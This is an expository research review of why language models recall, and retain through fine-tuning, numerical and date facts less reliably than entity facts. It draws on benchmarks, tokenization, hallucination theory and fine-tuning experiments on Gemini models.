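# Why quantitative facts resist fine-tuning and editing more than entity facts

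## What counts as a quantitative fact, and how a model writes a number

A large language model learns many facts about the world as it learns to continue text, and it stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies and researchers often want to add or correct facts after the main training has ended, but this seems to work less well for numbers than for names. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models further on facts about real and fictional subjects. The models retained numerical facts less reliably than categorical ones, such as which fossils are found together. The researchers could not identify the mechanism. There are several competing explanations, and distinguishing them requires a clear account of what a numerical fact is and how a model produces one.

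### Value, unit and property

A quantitative fact is a fact whose answer is a number or a date. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) breaks such facts into parts. A quantity is a value paired with a unit, and a numeric property is anything that a quantity naturally describes, such as a birth year, a population or a latitude. "Karl Popper was born in 1902" has a subject (the philosopher), a property (birth year), a value (1902) and a unit (the year). *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same parts for measurements drawn from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, where the Airbus A380 has a wingspan of 79.8 metres. Counts also fit this scheme, because Wikidata gives them the unit "1".

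An entity fact is a fact whose answer is a named thing: a person, a place, a language, an organisation. "Karl Popper was born in Vienna" is one. Researchers commonly write such a fact as a triple, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, define it as a head entity, a relation and a target entity. Both Popper facts fit into three slots, and the first two slots are almost the same. The third is where they part. The year 1903 is a better wrong answer than 1950, because years have an order and distances between them. "Graz" is just wrong. (Graz does lie nearer to Vienna than Paris does, but nothing in the names shows it.)

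### Numerals that measure and numerals that label

Many strings of digits don't state an amount. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed a test that still works well, which is to ask how we can change the numerals without defeating their purpose. If two football players swap shirt numbers, the numbers still identify them, so they are only labels, a "nominal" scale. On an "ordinal" scale, only the order carries information. On an "interval" scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity, but zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius. A "ratio" scale has a true zero, as lengths and counts do.

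A telephone number fails the test because a higher number is not more of anything, and two subscribers' lines would work just as well if the telephone company had given them each other's numbers. Semantic MediaWiki, software for storing structured data in wikis, accordingly has separate data types for quantities, telephone numbers and external identifiers. Disease codes are slightly less clear-cut because nearby codes can indicate related diseases. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, asthma is J45, and the codes around it also belong to diseases of the lungs and airways. But closeness between codes never indicates an amount, so a disease code is an identifier too.

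Stevens classifies calendar dates, like Celsius temperatures, as interval measurements. The gap from 1902 to 1912 equals the gap from 1950 to 1960, but no date is twice another. Birth years still count as quantitative facts, because order and distance are enough to make one wrong year closer to the truth than another. Some datasets separate dates from numbers. *MMhops-R1* (2025), which covers multi-step questions about images and text, classifies years and dates as "time" and reserves "numerical" for counts, percentages and measurements. A result about "numbers" may therefore leave out dates.

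Rankings are a borderline case. Fourth place is nearer to third than to tenth, but the gap between first and second may differ in size from the gap between second and third. *MMhops-R1* treats "4th" as a string, as it does names, and Göpfert and colleagues filter out ordinals when they match numbers to text. "About half" is a vague quantity. *CQE* (2023), a program that extracts quantities from text, represents each by its value, its unit, a modifier such as "roughly", and the thing measured. "About half" has a value of one half and the modifier "about", so a grader has to decide how far from one half an answer can be.

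Distinguishing magnitudes from identifiers helps test explanations of why numbers are hard for models. If models struggle because they represent size poorly, identifiers should not be affected, since they have no size. If models struggle because digit strings are arbitrary, a telephone number should be at least as hard as a population. Benchmarks tend to mix magnitudes and identifiers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) sorted about 200 numeric answers from a test of short factual questions and set aside 16 as identifiers, codes or data errors.

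### From tokens to a finished number

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. It looks up a list of numbers for each input token, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main parts of a layer. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward module transforms the result at each position. The model's internal state at a given layer and position is called an activation. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model writes all its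 text, including numbers, through this process, which is called next-token prediction.

A language model writes numbers as tokens, just as it writes other text. Some models have one token per digit, and others have tokens for groups of up to three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that early Llama models use single digits and newer ones use groups. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which, counting the decimal point, takes seven tokens with grouping (beginning 271, 828, 1) and seventeen with single digits.

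The token "271" could begin 2.71 million or a much smaller number, depending on how many digits follow. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, point out that a number's order of magnitude often becomes clear only late in the written text. The model seems to represent it earlier. They trained a small predictor on Llama 2 7B's activations from before the first digit, and it recovered the coming number's order of magnitude more than 90 percent of the time. The model was continuing a numerical series, though, and recalling a stored fact may work differently.

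Because the model writes in pieces, the probability of a whole number is a product, as *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) sets out for numerals of fixed width. With one token per digit, and given the question about Popper's birth, it is

P(1902) = P(1) × P(9 | 1) × P(0 | 19) × P(2 | 190),

where each factor is the probability of a digit given the digits already written. If every factor were 0.95, the model would write the right year 81 percent of the time, and a right seven-digit total only 70 percent. Real digits are not equally hard, of course. For a modern philosopher the opening "19" is nearly free.

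A long name such as "University of Massachusetts Amherst", one of the answers in *SimpleQA Verified*, also takes several tokens, and its probability is also a product of token probabilities. So length alone doesn't distinguish numbers from names. They may differ in how much the early tokens narrow down the later ones. Few continuations make sense after "University of Massachusetts", but any digit after "190" gives a plausible year.

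Training gives no credit for closeness either. It adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) notes that this loss treats all wrong number tokens alike. If the right last digit is 2, probability placed on 3 raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on 9. The loss also treats all wrong name tokens alike, but less information is lost that way with names than with numbers.

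### Ways of changing the answer

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so many people use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

xW + xW<sub>down</sub>W<sub>up</sub>,

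and training changes only the last two matrices. Their thinness is what saves the effort. A full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA for their experiments.

Knowledge editing aims to change one chosen fact. Zhang and colleagues require the edited model to answer differently on that fact and as before on every other. Taken literally, the second condition is too strict, because changing Popper's birth year should also change his age in 1945. Many editing methods compute a change to the weights of particular feed-forward layers. Yan and colleagues define the task as replacing one target entity with another. The target can also be a number, but the definition doesn't take its size into account.

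Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Heinzerling and Inui found directions that moved Llama 2's answer for Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one labeled "better", and makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on the pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a separate scoring model on them first. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the techniques that have reduced false answers such as common misconceptions. The label applies to the whole answer, so if the worse answer contains a wrong figure, the pair does not record how far off the figure was.

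The simplest method is to put the fact in the prompt, where the model can copy it. As a check on their experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept only the test tasks that the model solved five times out of five with the information in the prompt. So when a fine-tuned model failed on a number, the problem was probably in storing or retrieving the number, rather than in reading it or writing it down.

### When a near miss counts as right

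Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer, while tolerance scoring accepts any number within a stated distance of the true value. Haas and colleagues give a case in which the two disagree. A model was asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and answered 2,111,532, while the reference answer was 2,111,578. This was wrong under the older grading rule, which required agreement to the last significant figure, but right under the new rule, which accepted anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Although the question asked for the exact number, an error of 46 visitors in two million looks like knowledge of some kind.

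The allowed margin of error grows with the number. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium quantities can be off by about 1 percent, and quantities above 10,000 by about 5 percent. Writing such ranges into the reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on 1,073 questions, most of which did not ask for a number. That is roughly twenty more correct answers among some 200 numeric questions, or close to ten points on those alone. Strict scoring by itself can therefore produce a sizable gap between numbers and names. The same grader is also lenient with names. It ignores capitalization and word order, and accepts "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California".

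How much error a grader should tolerate depends on what the number is for. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numbers in Norwegian law, allows almost none, which is sensible when the answer is an age limit. It classes outdated values separately, so that a figure from an earlier version of the law does not count as a random error. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, uses a grader that treats a precise answer as evidence of knowledge even when it is slightly wrong. The grader accepts 73.5 seconds when the correct answer is 73, but rejects "about a minute" because anyone could guess that.

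### Hard as a number, or hard for other reasons

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers without appealing to the size of a number. No pattern in the training text lets a model work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they argue, the model should be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthdays when its main training ends. The argument would still hold if the days of the year had names instead of numbers. It also covers arbitrary names and titles, and when the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none got it right. They also blame scoring that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", since it rewards guessing.

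Quantitative facts often have all these handicaps at once. The figure for a company's total assets has many digits, can't be inferred from the rest of the text, appears in few documents, and is marked wrong unless every digit is correct. Popper's birthplace, "Vienna", is short and common, and only a modest number of cities were likely birthplaces for a philosopher of his generation. If a comparison finds that numbers are harder to teach than entities, the cause may therefore be their length, arbitrariness, rarity or strict scoring rather than the fact that they are numbers.

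## How well models recall names, dates and numbers before any further training

Language models recall numbers and dates less well than names in most tests that compare them, even when nobody has fine-tuned the models on those facts or edited them. Some of the difficulty of teaching numbers may therefore exist before fine-tuning or editing begins. It is less clear how large this initial gap is, or whether it arises because the answers are numbers.

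### Tests that sort questions by answer type

The most direct evidence comes from *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FACT-BENCH, a set of 20,000 questions based on Wikidata triples. The questions cover 90 properties with entity answers (such as birthplace and record label), 22 with dates, and 22 with numbers (such as a building's floors or a lake's area). The researchers kept a fact only if its answer also appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article, so it was probably in every model's training data. In each of 20 subject areas, half of the questions came from the most popular quarter of facts and half from the least popular quarter, measured by views of the subject's article.

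Yuan and colleagues tested 31 models on 2,000 hand-checked questions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 matched the reference answer exactly on 65.9 percent of questions, Meta's LLaMA 65B on about 52 percent and LLaMA 7B on 35 percent. These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The researchers charted the results by answer type for the GPT and LLaMA models and concluded that models are "less capable on date and numerical knowledge", but their text doesn't give the size of the gap. Among individual properties, models did well on those involving countries and poorly on those involving dates.

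Yuan and colleagues graded names slightly more leniently than numbers. For an entity answer, they also accepted any alias listed in Wikidata. For a number with a unit, they checked the unit too, so "500 km" and "500 kilometers" would pass for a length but "500" alone would not.

The best-known newer benchmarks don't report the gap, though they could have measured it properly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. Dates make up 32.8 percent of its answers, people 24.1 percent, numbers 15.3 percent and places 9.9 percent. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues don't give accuracy by answer type, and neither do Haas and colleagues for their cleaned-up version.

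Differences between SimpleQA scores for names, dates and numbers would be hard to interpret, because SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Almost half of its questions ask for a date or a number. That could be because models often get such questions wrong, or just because they are easy to write. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. In their cleaned-up version, they rebalanced the answer types, partly to avoid unfairly penalizing a model for a specific weakness such as handling dates.

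*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) could be used to compare recall of different types of fact. It labels each question with an answer type and gives acceptable ranges for numbers, such as 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene. The labels need checking first, though. One sample question about an athlete's record is labelled "Person", although the answer is "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws".

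The widest published gap comes from *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), a test of knowledge about US counties. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5 percent of the non-numerical questions correctly and 12.8 percent of the numerical ones. GPT-4.1 scored 47.0 and 6.2 percent. But the numerical questions ask for official statistics, while most of the others come from local news and Reddit threads. One sample question asks for a county's median household income without naming a year, although the figure changes every year. Web search raised GPT-4.1's score on the numerical questions only to 15.5 percent, which suggests that poor recall was not the whole problem. Gao and colleagues see a limitation in model design, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of the choice of questions.

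*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, has a similar weakness. It reports relatively low scores on questions answered in numerals, which gave models more trouble than they gave human players. But many of those questions require counting, such as how many of the 50 US states have a coastline, so a model could know every state's geography and still miscount.

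Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, come closer to a matched comparison by asking for a name and a date from the same fact. For example, they might ask who was the American president in 2005, and then when Bush was president. GPT-4 answered 31.4 percent of the name questions correctly but got both questions right for only 16.5 percent of the facts, so it missed the date for about half of the facts whose name it got right. Five other models missed the date for between 55 and 68 percent. This suggests that dates are harder to recall than names, but the date is often a span of years, so a model can get either the start or the end wrong. Models would also miss some facts on any second question, including one about another name. A fair test would also start with the dates a model got right and count the names it missed.

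### Errors in ChatGPT's biographies

Researchers can also let a model write freely and check what it gets wrong. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) did this with 157 biographies written by ChatGPT in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides the text into 18,785 short units and marks each as hallucinated (plausible but false or unsupported) or not. GPT-4o generated the initial labels based on an earlier project's fact-checks, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They call every unit an "entity", including phrases such as "strategic thinking", so the word is much broader here than in "entity fact".

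In biographies written by ChatGPT, numbers had a hallucination rate of 36.2 percent, against 13.4 percent for the names of people. The prompts lowered the rate for people. As Yeh and colleagues point out, each prompt named the person whose biography ChatGPT was to write, so ChatGPT could copy that name repeatedly without recalling anything. The rates for other kinds of named entity often exceeded 30 percent.

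The two figures also come from different ways of labeling words. The number rate covers every word that a grammatical tagger marks as a numeral, which would include the day and year in a date. The person rate comes from a separate program that recognizes named entities. Proper nouns are a better comparison because the same tagger marks them, and their rate was 30.9 percent, about five points below the rate for numbers. Even this gap may overstate the difference, because the proper nouns include copies of the subject's own name. Without those copies, the proper-noun rate would rise, perhaps to the level of numbers or above it. Ordinary nouns, at 33.6 percent, were nearly as bad as numbers.

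Hallucinations were also more common late in a sentence, with a rate of 9 percent in the first six words and 36 percent in the last six. Biographical sentences tend to open with the person and put dates and figures later, so numbers may seem harder to recall partly because they come near the end. Models also don't always recall numbers less accurately than the facts around them. In a sentence that Yeh and colleagues use as an example, ChatGPT gave a man's date of birth correctly but his town of birth incorrectly.

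### Counting the plausible answers

A model can often infer a person's native language from their name or birthplace, but it can't infer their birthday from other facts about them. If numerical facts tend to be like birthdays and entity facts tend to be like native languages, models will recall numbers less accurately than entities even if they handle digits perfectly well.

We can measure the information in an answer in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With n equally likely answers, identifying the right one takes log₂ n bits, so a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, ignoring leap years. When some answers are more likely than others, the average number of bits needed is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the answers, where p is the probability of each.

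Suppose someone born in Osaka has a 95 percent chance of being a native Japanese speaker, and ten other languages share the remaining 5 percent equally. Specifying that person's native language then takes only 0.45 bits on average, about a nineteenth of what a birthday takes. The table adds three more facts, with illustrative probabilities.

| Fact | Plausible answers | Average bits | Chance that the best guess is right |
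|---|---|---|---|
| Native language of someone born in Osaka | 11, one of them at 95 percent | 0.45 | 19 in 20 |
| Seven-digit total, accepted within 5 percent | about 23 distinguishable values | 4.5 | 1 in 23 |
| Birthday (day and month) | 365 | 8.5 | 1 in 365 |
| Founding year between 1500 and 2025 | about 500 | 9 | 1 in 500 |
| Seven-digit total, exact | 9 million | 23.1 | 1 in 9 million |

Li (2026) uses the founding year as an example in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test that estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Li argues that a model has to store the exact year because it can't derive it. Founding years cluster in recent centuries, but this only slightly reduces the information to be stored. If four-fifths of them fell within a 150-year span, each year would still take an average of 8.2 bits.

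By the estimates that Li cites, a model can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so the nine bits in a founding year need the equivalent of a few weights out of billions. Lack of room is therefore a poor explanation for a model's failure on any one number. It matters more that guessing helps so little with numbers. By contrast, a model that has forgotten someone's native language, or never saw it, will still usually guess it correctly, and an exact-match test will count the guess as knowledge.

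Wallat and colleagues provide a useful test of the argument because they varied the precision of the answer but not the kind of event. They gave models Wikipedia descriptions of events between 1750 and 2023 and asked for the dates. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0 percent and the right full date for 56.3 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 52.8 and 13.0 percent. If the years are equally likely, specifying the year takes 8.1 bits and specifying the day within it takes another 8.5, so the full date contains about twice as much information as the year. Both models were less accurate on full dates, which is the direction the argument predicts.

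This isn't a clean confirmation, however. Many documents that mention an event give only the year, so the day probably appeared less often in the models' training data. Two of the six models also did worse when asked for the month than when asked for the exact day, which the number of possible answers alone can't explain. Answers often didn't follow the requested date format, which may have interfered with the scoring. Llama's result for full dates is still far better than chance. Assuming that every answer with the right day also had the right year, Llama gave the right day for about a quarter of the events whose year it got right, compared with one in 365 by guessing.

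The number of plausible answers to a question doesn't necessarily depend on whether the answer is a number. FACT-BENCH includes questions about the number of cylinders in an engine, which is usually one of a handful of values, and about the name of someone's mother, which could be almost anything. If facts are harder to recall when they have more plausible answers, models should recall cylinder counts more easily than mothers' names once both kinds of fact are equally familiar. If models have trouble with numbers themselves, cylinder counts should be harder to recall than their bits suggest. We would learn much more from comparing numbers and names matched for both bits and familiarity than from another average over all numerical questions.

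### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues turn the birthday example into a theorem. In their setup, some questions come up more often than others. The correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a fixed list, with every answer equally likely and each draw independent of the others. The model learns from N training examples, which contain only correct answers and statements of "I don't know".

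The result depends on the singleton rate, s. This is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. Roughly, δ is the difference between how much probability the model puts on its more confident answers and how often such answers occur in the training distribution.

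The share of facts seen only once predicts the error rate, even though a model could memorize those facts, because it indicates how often facts the model never saw will come up. This follows from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who are mentioned only once, there are probably many more people who could have been mentioned but weren't. The share of one-time mentions, 20 percent, estimates the chance that the next mention will concern someone new. A calibrated model gives birthdays for people it never saw about as often as the training distribution does, and nearly all of those birthdays are wrong.

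With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong answers, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 18 percent. With only a million examples it falls to about 8 percent, so the rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate is accurate only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

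The number of wrong answers, m, enters the formula only through the term 2/m. With ten possible answers, that term is 22 percentage points, and the guarantee disappears. With 365 answers, it is about half a point, so increasing the count to the nine million possible values of a seven-digit total can raise the bound by only another half a point. Once there are a few hundred plausible answers, the theory gives no reason to expect longer numbers to be harder, and what matters is how many of the facts the model has seen. But the theory covers only unseen facts, so more digits could still make a fact harder to learn from one or two exposures.

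The proof makes strict assumptions, including that all possible answers are equally likely. Real answers rarely are. Populations and company accounts can be estimated roughly from related facts, and models have biases, such as favoring certain digits. The bound also assumes a calibrated model. Models tend to be calibrated at the end of their main training but often not after later training. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would avoid these errors by becoming miscalibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the main prediction in simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Repeating about 6 percent of the training examples made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations.

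Whether the bound applies to a name depends on how often the name recurs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, gives article titles as a case where hallucination is not statistically necessary. Few articles are missing from the training text altogether, because other articles cite them repeatedly. By the same reasoning, the bound should apply to the name of an obscure official's mother but not to the height of a famous mountain.

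### Popularity and strict scoring

Frequency also raises the most serious objection to reading these results as evidence about numbers. In FACT-BENCH, the popularity of the subject strongly predicted whether a model knew the answer. Yuan and colleagues balanced popularity within each subject area, but they don't report balancing it between answer types. Wikipedia article views also measure interest in the subject, not how often a particular fact about it appears. Thousands of documents may mention which country a mountain is in, while only a few give its height to the meter.

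A quantity can be very easy for models to recall when its subject is famous enough. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked three models about public figures and compared the answers with Wikidata. For the people they recognized, the models were right about age more than 97 percent of the time. They were right slightly less often, 95 to 97 percent of the time, about whether the person was alive, even though that question has only two possible answers. However, the correct answer can change after a model's training ends. These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to recall numbers.

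Popularity may also affect recall of a fact more than its storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, excluding any that a model could easily guess. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it fill in the answer or respond to a direct question. To test recall, they asked about the fact in several ways without the passage. The leading models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without time to reason. Storage differed by only a few points between popular and obscure facts, while recall often differed by more than 25. So when a model fails on an obscure population figure, the figure may still be in its weights. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that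 they didn't readily recall.

Strict scoring explains another part of the gap. In the table of bits, accepting a seven-digit total within 5 percent cuts the information needed from 23.1 bits to 4.5, less than a birthday requires. But such leniency makes no difference to many numerical questions. Haas and colleagues required exact answers to 89 of their roughly 200 numerical questions and allowed the narrow margin on 84 and the wide one on only 12. Even though Gao and colleagues accepted county statistics within 2 percent of the true value, no model without web search got more than 12.8 percent of them right.

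## Teaching Gemini numerical and categorical facts by fine-tuning

Tests of recall can't fully control for how often a model saw each fact in training. Fine-tuning gives researchers that control, because they can make up the facts and decide how often the model sees them. Zhao and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their experiment remains the most direct comparison of how well a model learns numbers versus other kinds of facts.

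The researchers started by comparing two common uses of fine-tuning, teaching a tone of voice and teaching facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro separately on example conversations in each of ten tones, such as sarcastic and melancholic, and an evaluator model matched 96.3 percent of the replies to the right tone. But when they fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, it answered only 11 percent of questions about them correctly. The questions often concerned dates and statistics, such as a heat index of 53 °C in the Philippine town of Iba, so numbers were one possible cause of the low score. The two tasks also differed in the amount to learn, the format of the training text and the similarity between training and test. The researchers then varied each of these separately.

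### How the experiment worked

The researchers took short Wikipedia articles about people, companies, plants and animals, and wrote a fictional counterpart for each subject. For example, the Swiss football referee Gottfried Dienst became Gotthard Dietrich. They made up 40 numerical, 40 categorical and 40 emotional facts about each fictional subject. One numerical fact is that Dietrich issued 317 yellow cards in his career. One categorical fact is that fossils of *Trithecagraptus*, an extinct sea creature, often lie close to those of the brachiopod *Nicolella*. One emotional fact is that Ruth Levin Baumgarten feels a profound satisfaction when her dough rises perfectly.

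Categorical facts include more than entity facts. The answer to some is a name, but in one example it is a park ranger's specialty, high-elevation trails. The paper's examples of numerical facts are mostly two- or three-digit counts, so the results may not apply to dates or totals with more digits.

Each training set covered 20 facts about one subject, 200 facts about ten subjects, or about 4,000 facts about some 200 subjects. The facts appeared in one of five formats: direct questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play in which the model answered as the subject, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems that used the fact as an intermediate step. Each subject got about 200,000 characters of training text in every format, or 10,000 per fact. In the question-and-answer format, this was about 777 pairs for 20 facts. Training repeated the text 100 times, so each fact appeared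 nearly 4,000 times, which makes lack of exposure an implausible reason for a wrong answer.

Each of the nearly 700 fine-tuned models then took six tests, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. The tests were direct questions, conversational questions, role-play questions, filling in a blank in an article, completing a truncated article, and reasoning problems. In a check of the candidate questions, Gemini could answer about 99 percent of them when the fact was in its prompt. If a third of the questions were numerical, at least 97 percent of those must have passed, even if every failure involved a number, so Gemini could evidently read these numbers and write them down.

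### Which facts the models retained

Numerical facts were consistently harder to retain than categorical ones, while emotional facts were usually at least as easy as categorical ones. This pattern held for both Pro and Flash. The paper's text doesn't give an average size for the gap. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues write more cautiously that numerical information "can be harder" to retain.

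When fine-tuned on 20 facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 98 percent accuracy with some combinations of training format and test, but only 20 or 25 percent with others. For each combination, the researchers trained models on ten different sets of facts, which gives about 200 answers and a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. A small gap in one combination could therefore be chance, but chance wouldn't explain why numerical facts scored lower so consistently.

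The training format made a large difference. Question-and-answer training gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning, and it beat article-style training even on the article-completion tests. Article-style training did relatively poorly throughout, and after it the gap between numerical and categorical facts was especially wide on the fill-in-the-blank test.

One possible reason is that a training example can contain many numbers, and the model has to attach each one to the right property. A sample article of about 200 words on the shrub *Ephedra khinganica* gives sixteen numbers besides the year 2023, including 142 valleys, 5,380 hectares, 83 stomata (leaf pores) per square millimeter and 193 seeds a year. A question-and-answer pair has far fewer. In one, the user asks how many authors Nadeem Faraz has cited as influences, and the answer is 10. The reasoning examples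 also contain many numbers. One works through the size of the Australian parliament (151 members and 76 senators, or 227 in all, half of which is roughly 114) before it reaches the fact to be learned, that an invented diplomat met 107 parliamentarians. Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the number of competing figures, so this explanation remains a guess.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between facts about real subjects, invented subjects and a persona for the model to adopt. As the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell roughly as a power law, with each tenfold increase cutting it by about the same proportion, even though the amount of training text grew with the number of facts. The larger runs used one training set per combination instead of ten. The trend pools numerical and categorical facts, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls more for numerical facts as the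 number of facts increases.

### The right size but the wrong number

When a fine-tuned model got a number wrong, its answer nearly always had the right order of magnitude but usually wasn't close. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an article describes a campaign to pay for the legal defence of activists in Canada. The training data put the number of individual donors at 578, and the model filled in 912, which is 58 percent too high. The paper doesn't tally errors by distance, so this pattern is only an informal observation, but it still helps distinguish between possible explanations.

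The model's misses apparently don't cluster around the true value, at 560 or 600, as they should if it had stored an approximate amount. If it had learned the digits in order and got one wrong, many misses would keep the first digit and land in the five hundreds. Strict scoring can't explain much of the gap either, because accepting answers within 5 percent would count few answers as correct that miss by as much as 912 does.

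The model might also have recalled a number that belongs to another fact. That should often produce the wrong order of magnitude, because the numbers for one subject vary so much in size. If a model swapped the sixteen numbers in the *Ephedra* article at random, the wrong number would have as many digits as the right one only about a third of the time. Swaps between similar facts could still account for some errors. Searching for 912 elsewhere in the training data could help check this.

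The errors look most like informed guesses. The question suggests the order of magnitude, since a campaign that "demonstrated the public's concern" probably had hundreds or thousands of donors. A random three-digit guess would land within 10 percent of 578 only 13 percent of the time. So the right order of magnitude isn't good evidence that the model retained part of the fact. Testing for retention would require asking Gemini the same questions before fine-tuning and measuring how often it got the order of magnitude right, a comparison the researchers don't report. The training loss doesn't reward numerical closeness, so it wouldn't by itself have moved a guess of 912 toward 578.

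Guessing explains what the wrong answers look like, but not why there are more of them for numbers. Perhaps the model failed to retrieve numbers such as 578 more often than categorical answers such as *Nicolella*. Or perhaps it failed equally often on both, but guessed correctly more often when the answer wasn't a number.

### What the matched pairs control for

To make the facts comparable, Zhao and colleagues wrote them in pairs that were meant to be mutually exclusive and taught the model one fact from each pair, chosen at random. In one pair, Dietrich issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards. In another, *Trithecagraptus* fossils lie near either *Nicolella* or the trilobite *Asaphus*. Because the choice was random, a model couldn't do well on both versions of a fact by relying on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

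But each pair matches two numbers or two names, while the result about numbers depends on comparing a number with a name, such as 317 with *Nicolella*.

A model can sometimes guess an answer it hasn't learned. If it knows nothing about Dietrich but assumes that a long career produces between 200 and 500 yellow cards, with every total equally likely, it has one chance in 301 of writing 317. It might also be asked which brachiopod often lies near *Trithecagraptus*. If it knows 30 brachiopods from the right geological period and they all seem equally likely, it has one chance in 30 of naming the right one. The name is about ten times easier to guess, but a success rate of 3 percent would hardly be noticeable in the results.

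Other categorical facts are much easier to guess. In one pair, the Smithsonian's natural history museum in Washington either exhibited *Trithecagraptus* fossils in 2017 or held a workshop about them that year. This categorical fact also contains a number, the year. Both versions could be true, so they aren't mutually exclusive. They also name the same museum, so choosing randomly between them doesn't make the museum harder to guess. If a question asks which American museum featured the fossils, the Smithsonian is an excellent guess. Emotional facts can be easy to guess too. Most people would guess correctly that a keen baker feels something like satisfaction when her dough rises.

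A little arithmetic shows how much such guesses could matter. If a model has learned a share L of the facts, and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then

accuracy = L + (1 − L) × g.

Suppose Gemini learns numerical and categorical facts equally well, never guesses a number correctly, and guesses a categorical answer correctly one time in five. If it has learned 80 percent of each, it will score 80 percent on numerical facts and 84 percent on categorical ones. If it has learned only 20 percent of each, it will score 20 percent and 36 percent. The gap grows from 4 points to 16 even though the two kinds of fact are equally hard to learn.

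This fits the finding that the gap was especially wide after article-style training, which taught the models relatively little. The fill-in-the-blank test would also encourage guessing, since the rest of the article surrounds the missing words. But the evidence is weak, because almost any difference in difficulty will look small when both scores are near 100 percent, and the crowding of numbers in the articles would also widen the gap.

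Length is unlikely to be the cause in these examples. The number 317 takes at most three tokens, and a rare name such as *Nicolella* probably takes at least as many. The earlier pieces of a name make the later ones easier to predict, but only once the model has produced the right beginning.

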